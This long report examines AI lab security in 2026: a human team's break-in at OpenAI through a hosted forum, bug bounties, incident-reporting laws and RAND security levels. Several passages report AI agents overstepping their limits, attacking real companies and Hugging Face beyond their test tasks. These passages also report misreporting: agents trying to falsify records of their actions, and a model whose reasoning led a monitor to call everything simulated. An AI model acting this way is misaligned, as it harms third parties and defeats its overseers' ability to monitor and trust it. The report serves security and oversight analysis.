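OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, spanning six of those runs, in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. However, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

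In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

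The methods were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. This matches Hacktron's experience in HEIF Heist. It also means that breaking into an ordinary company takes much less skill than Hacktron used against OpenAI's forum.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes than to misbehaviour by its models. A later assessment withdrew that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

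In this assessment, Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. This result is a warning for OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's monitors also look at actions, which should help, but they could fail in a similar way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

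### The agents and Hacktron compared

| | Hacktron at OpenAI | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Three researchers chose it | The agents chose it during a test |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Time | Under 72 hours from first finding to repository | About 44 hours from first leaked data to copied code |
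| Restraint | One harmless pull request, then a halt | Four repositories copied and many credentials taken |
| Detection | Hacktron reported itself | Hugging Face's monitoring found it |

No person decided that the agents should break into Hugging Face, so it is harder to say who is to blame than in Hacktron's case, where researchers chose to enter employees' accounts and can be asked to justify it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) asked why the US had not charged OpenAI under the country's main anti-hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released the worm deliberately, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents. But OpenAI also restarted its tests two days after finding that its package server had been taken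 over, so it can't attribute everything to surprise.

Outsiders could not have used the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the independent inquiry, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, and even that model was running without its usual safeguards. Hacktron used models that Anthropic sold, though it may have had special access to one of them, so its break-in is better evidence of what outside attackers could do in July 2026. The agents' attack suggests what outside attackers may be able to do with later models, and OpenAI expects criminals to adopt similar groups of agents.

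OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the tools and instructions of its commercial products. This is reassuring about models that stray from an assignment, but much less relevant when someone like Pedhapati deliberately asks a model for an exploit.

The two attacks took similar amounts of time, but the agents made thousands of failed attempts, while Hacktron's researchers knew where to look. If hundreds of agents can make up for not knowing where to look by trying many approaches, a lab can't count on attackers' lack of knowledge to protect it.

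Hacktron stopped because its researchers chose to. OpenAI's agents also did less harm than they could have, probably more because their goal was narrow than because of any concern for Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune reported. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. They might have deleted data with the same access if their goal had required it.

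Hugging Face caught the agents, but it might not have caught Hacktron, because one person using an employee's valid session to open a pull request is much harder to notice than hundreds of agents making thousands of failed attempts.

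## What OpenAI paid, disclosed and changed

OpenAI learned of the July break-in from the Hacktron researchers who had carried it out, and confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report. It paid Hacktron a $6,500 bounty on 1 September, 38 days after the report, and Hacktron published its account on 13 September. In November OpenAI raised its bounties and took Hacktron on as a testing partner.

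Trent, who is otherwise harshly critical of OpenAI's security, calls the quick fix "real incident response". OpenAI deserves credit for it, especially because it made the fix on a Saturday. But its job was easier than Discourse's, because it ran the login system itself and could change it without asking anyone to install an update.

Hacktron's timing was reasonable too. Many security researchers give a company 90 days before they publish, a limit that Google's Project Zero popularized, and they often publish sooner once a fix is available. Hacktron waited 47 days after Discourse's advisory, and people who run their own forums had that time to rebuild them. Debian 12 users benefited less from the delay because Debian still lists that version as vulnerable.

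### Why the forum was outside the bounty programme

rootxharsh and colleagues reproduced the comment OpenAI added when it paid the bounty. OpenAI wrote that testing of the Discourse-hosted forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program" and that the award was for "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", which means it paid only for the sign-in flaw.

Companies' programmes for reporting flaws commonly exclude services that a supplier runs for them. The supplier may keep other customers' data on the same machines, and a customer can't normally give strangers permission to attack a server it doesn't own. Discourse has its own programme, which Hacktron used after the break-in.

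The exclusion matters legally because liability under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends largely on whether the computer's owner authorised the access. A bounty programme authorises access in advance, within its scope. Most programmes also include a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who keep to the rules. OpenAI tells researchers that it values "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to its bounty page for the rules. A researcher who acts in good faith but outside those rules does not have the same protection.

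Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to get a flaw fixed and is designed to avoid harm. Much of Hacktron's conduct fits this description, because the researchers reported what they found, proposed one harmless change and stopped. They also entered employees' accounts hours after the first report, which is harder to defend because OpenAI already had a description of the problem. The policy does not prevent a company from suing or bind prosecutors in India, where CBS News places the firm.

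OpenAI and Discourse both chose to cooperate with Hacktron. Another company might have called its lawyers, and a researcher who copies Hacktron's approach relies on the goodwill of at least two companies. OpenAI's careful wording was probably meant to stop other researchers from concluding that they could now test excluded systems.

Excluding the forum from the programme gave honest researchers a reason to stay away from a server that led to OpenAI's staff accounts, but criminals could ignore the exclusion. Adding the forum would have needed Discourse's agreement. With that agreement, OpenAI could have set up a separate copy of the forum, with test accounts and the same login, and invited researchers to attack it.

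A researcher might also have found the sign-in flaw without attacking the forum, perhaps by logging in with their own account and checking which permissions the forum's login asked for. They would then have reported only that a help forum's tokens had more permissions than they needed, and a busy team could easily have given that a low priority. OpenAI could not have misjudged Hacktron's report in this way because it came with a pull request in the company's main repository.

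### The argument over $6,500

Trent repeats a complaint by the commentator Theo Jaffee, who argued that Hacktron could have sold the same access for far more than OpenAI paid. Jaffee suggested "1,000 times" the bounty, which would be $6.5 million, and "$100 million", which would be more than 15,000 times. Trent doesn't defend either number. He argues that the bounty was tiny compared with the value of what it protected, and that a different team would not have stopped and reported the access.

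Judging by RAND's estimates, $6.5 million is a more believable price than $100 million. A leading state service that can mount its own operation for up to $10 million has little reason to pay a stranger $100 million. That price is also higher than RAND's figure for training GPT-4, which is a lot for a repository that reportedly holds no model weights.

The higher figure is plausible for some buyers. A company that spends $2 billion on computing would save $100 million if a secret method cut that cost by 5%. But it would be buying stolen code from people it couldn't trust, with no way to inspect it before paying, and OpenAI could sue if it found out.

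A more basic problem with the comparison is that OpenAI paid for a description of a flaw, while Jaffee's buyer would be paying for stolen code. Hacktron had no stolen code to sell. To get some, its researchers would have had to commit a serious crime, and then find a buyer who would neither cheat them nor turn them in. Much of a black-market price compensates the seller for those risks.

The flaw on its own would probably have sold for much less than the code. Brokers pay the most for flaws in products such as phones, because a good one works on millions of devices until their owners update them. The sign-in flaw worked against only one company, which fixed it within a day of hearing about it. A buyer would have had to use it quickly, before OpenAI noticed.

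Companies also have good reason not to base bounties on the damage an attacker could do. Researchers who are paid more for reaching more valuable systems have an incentive to keep going after they have confirmed the flaw, and perhaps to copy some code as proof. An employee might be tempted to plant a flaw for a friend to find. OpenAI's bounties need to be high enough that skilled, honest researchers spend their time on its systems instead of another company's, but they don't need to outbid criminals, because those researchers would never sell to them.

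The $6,500 bounty looks low even by that standard. At the $200 an hour implied by Pedhapati's April estimate, it would pay for 32.5 hours of work, or less than 11 hours for each of the three researchers. The break-in alone stretched over three days. Meta once paid Jaiswal nearly 18 times as much for a single flaw.

eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March of that year, so Hacktron received 6.5% of the maximum. OpenAI said what the award was for but not how it set the amount. It may have rated the flaw as less severe because an attacker first had to take control of another site. That would be defensible for most sign-in flaws, but in this case three people had just shown that the first step was possible.

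Hacktron had reasons besides the bounty to do the work. Its post invites companies that process HEIC and AVIF images to get in touch, and a break-in at OpenAI is excellent advertising for its security testing. An independent researcher with nothing to sell would have had much less reason to spend those days on OpenAI. Jaffee and Trent are right that the bounty was too small, but the price of stolen code is a poor guide to how large it should have been.

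### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI has said fairly little about the break-in. Its statements to reporters cover the bounty, the repair of the forum's tokens and part of the damage. In the published accounts, OpenAI doesn't say how many employees' accounts Hacktron entered, how long the flaw had existed, or whether anyone else had used it before July.

The question of earlier use matters most to the forum's members, whose ChatGPT accounts were at risk. OpenAI could have checked its records for signs of it, but activity from a stolen token can look much like ordinary use, so even a careful search might have missed an intruder.

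OpenAI did not publish a prominent post about the episode. Its *Security* page, which collects its security announcements, lists nine posts from 4 August to 30 September 2026. One is about the Hugging Face incident and another is about outside tests that involved OpenAI's models, but no title refers to Hacktron or the forum. In May, by contrast, OpenAI published its own account of the TanStack malware within two days.

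OpenAI had a practical reason to make an announcement in May, because Mac users had to update their apps before the company withdrew its old certificates. In July it could revoke the tokens itself, so users had nothing to do. It also knew who the intruders were and that they meant to publish. Staying silent was useful at first, because an announcement before Discourse and Debian released their fixes would have helped attackers.

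That reason had become much weaker by the middle of August. Other companies also attach their own logins to forums that a supplier hosts. If OpenAI had published an account of the incident then, some of them would have checked their tokens about a month before Hacktron's post prompted them to.

### Whether the law required a report

No law written for frontier AI seems to have required OpenAI to report the break-in. European data protection law may have, because the researchers entered people's accounts.

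| Law | Incidents a company must report | Deadline | Hacktron's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Access to weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Too early, and not covered |
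| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | Probably not covered |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Possibly covered |

SB 53 requires companies that train the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Hacktron's access was none of these. The researchers reached code, not weights, nobody was hurt, and no model had escaped its developer's control. A change to a README also falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

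The wording on weights is surprisingly narrow, covering unauthorised access only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied OpenAI's best model and ran it without hurting anyone, OpenAI would have no duty under that heading to tell California. The legislature was concerned with physical catastrophe and treated stolen weights as one possible cause. But a theft can take months or years to cause harm, and an early warning would be more useful than a report after someone is hurt.

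The heading on deception comes closer to fitting the Hugging Face attack than Hacktron's. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions, so the heading arguably applies, though lawyers could dispute whether this met the last condition.

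New York's law would have made no difference. It takes effect more than five months after the break-in, and lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely. Its reporting deadline is shorter, but it covers the same narrow set of events.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these incidents by their results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI has signed a code of practice on how to meet this duty, which goes further by giving companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, including the theft of its weights.

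Hacktron's limited access to openai/openai would be weak grounds for claiming such a breach, even though the repository reportedly holds algorithmic code. The claim would be much stronger if an attacker had spent a week copying training code.

The GDPR is the law most likely to have required OpenAI to report the breach, because it covers any unauthorised access to personal data, even if nobody is harmed. Hacktron had administrator access to a forum with members around the world, and it entered ChatGPT accounts that could contain private conversations. A company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning about such a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people affected at risk. OpenAI could have argued that the risk was low because the researchers stopped and reported themselves, but it would also have needed to be reasonably confident that nobody else had used the flaw.

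Regulators usually keep these notifications confidential, so OpenAI may have sent one without the public knowing. A company that decides not to notify must still keep an internal record of the breach and its reasons for not notifying.

These laws mostly don't cover source code. If an intruder copied a lab's training methods without accessing weights or customers' data and without hurting anyone, the lab might not have to tell any of these authorities. The public would learn of the theft only if the lab, the intruder or a journalist revealed it, as happened with the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI.

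### Larger bounties in November

OpenAI raised its bounties at the start of November 2026. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

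The change at the top was smaller than it looks from the headline figure. The base maximum had been $100,000 since March 2025, so the new record is due entirely to bonuses. Researchers who find ordinary serious flaws will benefit much more from the increase.

Hacktron does not benefit from the increase because OpenAI paid it about two months before the announcement. OpenAI promised to apply the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and to top up bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. If OpenAI had taken another five weeks to decide on the award, Hacktron might have received several times as much.

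The same finding would probably earn more today. ChatGPT and Codex are both core products, and a flaw that lets an outsider take over employees' accounts in both would be hard to rate below critical. Multiplying Hacktron's $6,500 by four, in line with the average increase, gives $26,000, within the new range for critical flaws. To get near $172,000, a researcher would need OpenAI to call the flaw exceptional, plus large bonuses, some of which depend on a five-tier loyalty programme that favours people who report to OpenAI regularly.

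Pogorelec describes larger bounties but no change to the forum's exclusion from the bounty program. Someone who repeated Hacktron's route could still expect payment only for OpenAI's part of the problem, and would still have no permission from OpenAI to attack the forum's server, which Discourse runs.

The bonus for high-quality reports may create a problem. OpenAI wants a proof of concept (a working demonstration of a flaw) that isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates its impact. This helps engineers write a fix, but demonstrating impact was also Hacktron's reason for entering employees' accounts after its first report. If OpenAI pays extra for impact, it needs to state clearly where a demonstration should stop. Researchers could prove the same thing with test accounts, without reading anyone's conversations.

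OpenAI also plans short campaigns, with separate bonuses, for newly launched features. These make sense because few people have examined new code, but they are less likely to draw attention to a help forum or the permissions of its login.

### The sprint with Cathedral

On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another internal security sprint, a short period in which staff concentrate on finding and fixing weaknesses. Researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences alongside its own teams. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, said OpenAI was "setting an important example", though praise would be expected from a new partner. The announcement covered preparations, so it contained no results.

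OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an earlier sprint, an internal "code red" that involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. Staff were told to put the work ahead of everything except critical business operations. The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's models to find flaws, reproduce them and test fixes.

Much of the Defense Factory deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. OpenAI says it merges duplicate reports, tests whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and makes sure every finding has a confirmed owner. Reviewers receive tested patches with supporting evidence, and a separate check follows once a fix is in use. This work matters more as AI makes flaws easier to find, because thousands of reports may do little to make a company safer if no one is clearly responsible for them.

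Ownership was also part of the problem in July. Trent argues that nobody along the route treated the image decoder as a security boundary. OpenAI can assign owners to its own systems but not to a library inside a supplier's server, so it also has to limit what an intruder on that server could reach.

### The partnership with Hacktron

OpenAI and Hacktron announced a partnership on 6 November that addresses that problem more directly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), the work will assess whether OpenAI's systems remain secure when they interact with outside services. The partnership is separate from the sprint with Cathedral.

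Hacktron also gets access to Daybreak Red, one of two levels of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving approved security specialists its models for cyber work. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* recommends Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for "advanced, authorized testing". Hacktron, which used a rival's models to break into OpenAI in July, can now use OpenAI's models to test the company.

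OpenAI's specialised models have become better at this work. EconoTimes reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, so GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. A tester with such a model should be able to examine many more connections than three people could in July.

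Hacktron's researchers now have permission to attack OpenAI's own systems, which solves the legal problem they faced there in July. They would still need a supplier's agreement to attack that supplier's servers. The partnership may also set an awkward example, because OpenAI stressed that the forum was out of scope and then partnered with the people who had ignored that limit. A young security company could reasonably conclude that one major break-in would help it more than years of bug reports that follow the rules.

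The partnership also gives Hacktron a reason to criticise OpenAI less in future. Hacktron published its unflattering account 54 days before the partnership became public, and there is little sign that the relationship softened it. Readers should be more cautious about anything Hacktron now writes on how well OpenAI has fixed its security.

OpenAI does not appear to have attributed any of the November measures to the break-in. It says the larger bounties are meant to encourage independent researchers, and argues more generally that AI is helping attackers find flaws faster. Brockman tied the company's security push to the Hugging Face incident, which he said "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He wrote this on 17 August, more than three weeks after Hacktron's report, so he may well have had both events in mind.

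OpenAI's choice of Hacktron to test its connections to outside services is hard to explain without the break-in, in which Hacktron reached OpenAI's code through an outside forum. The larger bounties and the sprint with Cathedral fit a wider effort that was already under way, and OpenAI might have done both even without the break-in.

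## How secure labs say they are, and how experts judged the gap

Most public discussion of labs' security uses a five-level scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level means a lab can probably stop a particular kind of attacker from stealing its weights, whether over a network, through an employee or by breaking into a building.

### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers the lab should usually stop | RAND's picture of such an attacker |
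|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | About 10 experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
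| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND suggests security measures for each level, but nobody certifies that a lab has reached one. Anyone who says a lab is at level 3 is making a judgement, which depends on how much they could see.

Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for data centres at that level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the highest-priority state operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who helped devise the scale, calls for a national effort to get American AI systems to level 5.

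Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. A lab could then drop a security level without changing its defenses, so a rating from 2024 is weak evidence of how secure a lab is at the end of 2026 unless someone has repeated the assessment.

### A second scale for code and know-how

The 2024 scale covers only weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a scale for the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. It uses the same five kinds of attacker, but the defences differ because this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

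The first two levels require ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, networks divided into separate parts, and checks on suppliers. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might work in isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, go through government-style vetting, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help.

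The central principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or computers have all of it. OpenAI's monorepo goes against this principle.

A lab can reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A small team might read such a lab's code and still have very little chance of copying its models.

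They also thought most frontier developers might already have the measures for the first two levels. OpenAI's forum tokens had excessive permissions, which is evidence against this in OpenAI's case.

### What the companies promise

Labs' published security commitments are mostly about model weights. Anthropic's best-known one is its ASL-3 Security Standard, which it first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal groups and employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights.

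According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards in its August 2026 risk report, along with state attackers who combine several zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about).

Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 has a chapter on weight security and describes monitoring of pull requests. The report is about harm caused by the model itself, so the monitoring is mainly a defence against a model that sabotages code. It might also catch an intruder who opens a pull request from an employee's account, as Hacktron did at OpenAI, but it would be much less useful against one who only reads code.

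The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with a high level of dangerous capability, including restricted access, several layers of defence and checks on software from suppliers. All three would have helped against Hacktron if OpenAI had applied them fully to the forum's login and to Codex. But the framework is about dangerous models and sets no particular standard for a help forum or an employee's ChatGPT account.

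Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. An outsider can at least compare these levels with an assessment, which is difficult with a phrase like "highly protected". They also concern theft of the models, not of the code.

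Meta and xAI promise less. Meta's February 2025 framework promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. In August 2025 xAI said its security could keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. If that is accurate, xAI is somewhere near level 3.

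The law helps explain why companies concentrate on weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not how they secure source code. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule on incidents, under which any unauthorised copying or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code would not have met that condition either.

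According to the public broadcaster KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. A security standard has less force if a company can keep training after missing it.

### The December 2026 assessment

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below security level 3 for their model weights. According to Faisal, who summarised the story, a lab at that level can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

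Other summaries are less exact. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below level 3 and calls that level a required standard, although RAND's scale doesn't set requirements. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) concludes only that neither company has enough protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks, which holds whether they are at level 3 or slightly below it.

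Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can study published policies and past mistakes, and perhaps talk to former employees, but can't check who can copy model weights. The true security level could be higher or lower than the assessments suggest. Reuters also could not verify the newspaper's report.

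Faisal says Anthropic had already conceded in its August report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no frontier developer could stop the most sophisticated attackers. So although Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether it has fully reached level 3, neither side thinks it is at level 4.

The admission counts in Anthropic's favour in one respect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that he had been sceptical about such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. His view depended on the company not leaving out the worst. A lab that publishes its weaknesses can look less secure than one that says nothing, so comparisons based on public admissions are unfair to the more open company.

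Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that both companies were recruiting from the US intelligence services to improve their defences against spies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. The chief executive of the intelligence company Strider said that large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. Former intelligence officers should be most useful against recruited insiders and other human spying, which worried RAND's specialists most, and are less likely to check what a forum's login token can do.

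### Where the break-in falls on the scale

By resources alone, Hacktron was a level-2 attacker. Three people worked for at most three days, or nine days of labour in total, which is less than the several weeks of one person's work that RAND assumes at that level. They spent under $3,000 on AI for the whole image-decoder campaign, well within RAND's level-2 budget of $10,000. A level-3 attacker has about three times as many people as Hacktron used, several months and up to $1 million.

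Those numbers understate the researchers' capability. rootxharsh and colleagues had begun studying frontier AI companies months earlier, so the 72 hours exclude the time they spent learning how OpenAI's services fit together. They were also specialists, whereas RAND's level-2 attacker is only broadly capable, and Claude did work on the exploit that might otherwise have taken a specialist weeks. Hacktron therefore belongs between levels 2 and 3, probably closer to 2.

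That doesn't prove OpenAI's code was below level 2, because a lab at a given level will probably stop such attackers, but not always. If a lab stops nine out of ten attackers and ten teams attack independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets in, and OpenAI surely faces far more than ten.

OpenAI could reasonably blame bad luck for the forum breach, since several sessions with Opus 4.8 had failed before Opus 5 succeeded. Luck is a poor explanation for the sign-in flaw, because any team could have exploited it. Until OpenAI fixed that flaw, it was relying on a supplier's forum software to protect its staff accounts.

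Hacktron did not directly test OpenAI's rating for weight security, because it reached only code and accounts, which a lab can keep separate from its weights. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's research network in the same month are better evidence about that rating.

An attacker with access to a staff account could do more damage if employees kept model weights on their own computers. In a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still stored weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that she expected labs to move them into data centres. No published report says that the employees affected by Hacktron had weights on their computers.

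### How specialists interpreted it

CBS News drew the broadest conclusion, saying the break-in showed "how vulnerable frontier labs are". Specialists have disagreed more about what kind of weakness OpenAI had and who could exploit it than about whether it was vulnerable.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is worried about attacks by states. Rosen told the Financial Times, commenting on the December assessments, that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3, which is well below what a lab would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs spend too little on protecting their technology given how dangerous they say it is, and that governments should require them to do more.

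Neither of these comments was about Hacktron. The break-in strengthens their case on source code, since it took only three people to reach it. It adds little to their case on weights, which rests on the assessments and Anthropic's own admission.

Trent blames ordinary security mistakes, and contrasts the labs' talk of superintelligence and hostile states with the help forum, Debian package and login shortcut that led to OpenAI's code. Trent tells the labs to "stop confusing product velocity with a security program".

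The problems Trent and Rosen describe overlap, because a state attacker would also use the forum as a way in. It has no reason to use a valuable zero-day on a lab's servers if a known flaw in a supplier's image decoder will get it to the same code. Fixing ordinary mistakes would not stop a determined state, but it would force it to use more expensive methods that fewer countries have.

Other specialists have focused on how AI affects the cost of an attack. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs predicted that over the next few months hackers would use AI agents to make existing operations cheaper and faster, and would mostly not try new techniques. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) published his prediction three days after Hacktron had used AI in much the same way at OpenAI, though hardly anyone outside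 the two companies could have known.

Teruel also pointed out that labs can add filters to their own models but not to open-weight models that people have downloaded. Arkose Labs sells protection against online attacks, so it benefits from such warnings, but this one is hard to dispute.

Andrew Jones of Adaptive Security gave Axios more practical advice, which was to limit what internal AI agents can access and keep records of what they do. Records from Codex would have helped OpenAI work out what the researchers had seen, but would not have kept anyone out.

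On 27 August OpenAI and Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other signatories in an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the letter called on governments and technology companies to act immediately. OpenAI signed it 33 days after Hacktron entered its staff accounts and 17 days before Hacktron told the public. OpenAI therefore had unusually good evidence for the warning but had not published that evidence, though it had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

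A more favourable interpretation is that the system worked. Outsiders found and reported the flaw, OpenAI fixed its side within a day, and the public eventually got a detailed account. Hacktron thanked OpenAI and Discourse for their attention to detail and for resolving the issue quickly.

That praise is fair for what OpenAI did after the first report. But OpenAI learned of the intrusion only because the intruders reported it, and there is no public evidence that it would have noticed someone who came to steal. Trent adds that a quick repair doesn't excuse the design of the login system.

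In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, a separate incident, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another". Its controls were not independent in Hacktron's case, because no separate check stopped the researchers once they had a valid token.

Pedhapati, one of the intruders, wrote in *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* that the attack on Hugging Face might be the "most concerning" event to come out of OpenAI. He seems to have been more alarmed by it than most people were by his own intrusion. He had broken into a major lab with two colleagues, so he had some reason to worry about hundreds of agents doing similar work without being asked.

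### Whether other labs are as exposed

Hacktron set out to study frontier AI companies, and the break-in it described in detail was at OpenAI. It has not said how many other labs it examined or how hard it tried, so its published account doesn't show whether OpenAI's security was worse than theirs. If the team spent weeks on Anthropic and Google and found nothing, OpenAI was unusually weak, but if it stopped at OpenAI because it succeeded there first, the others could be just as exposed.

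Fredrikson's view that anyone could suffer the same thing depends on OpenAI being at least as secure as other companies. The December assessments support this a little, because they rated OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level. But they graded the security of model weights, and two labs that protect their weights equally well can have very different login systems.

Anthropic has had its own problem with outside access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's later account of what appears to be the April 2026 Mythos Preview episode. A few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90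 minutes of a tip from an outsider.

Nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks. But the episode resembles Hacktron's at OpenAI in that each company fixed the problem quickly after someone reported it, and neither seems to have found it on its own.

The best-documented theft at Google was by an insider. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files contained know-how rather than a trained model, so the case supports RAND's view that know-how is hard to contain. The case doesn't show how secure Google's login system is, and no one has published an outside attack on Google's AI code comparable to Hacktron's.

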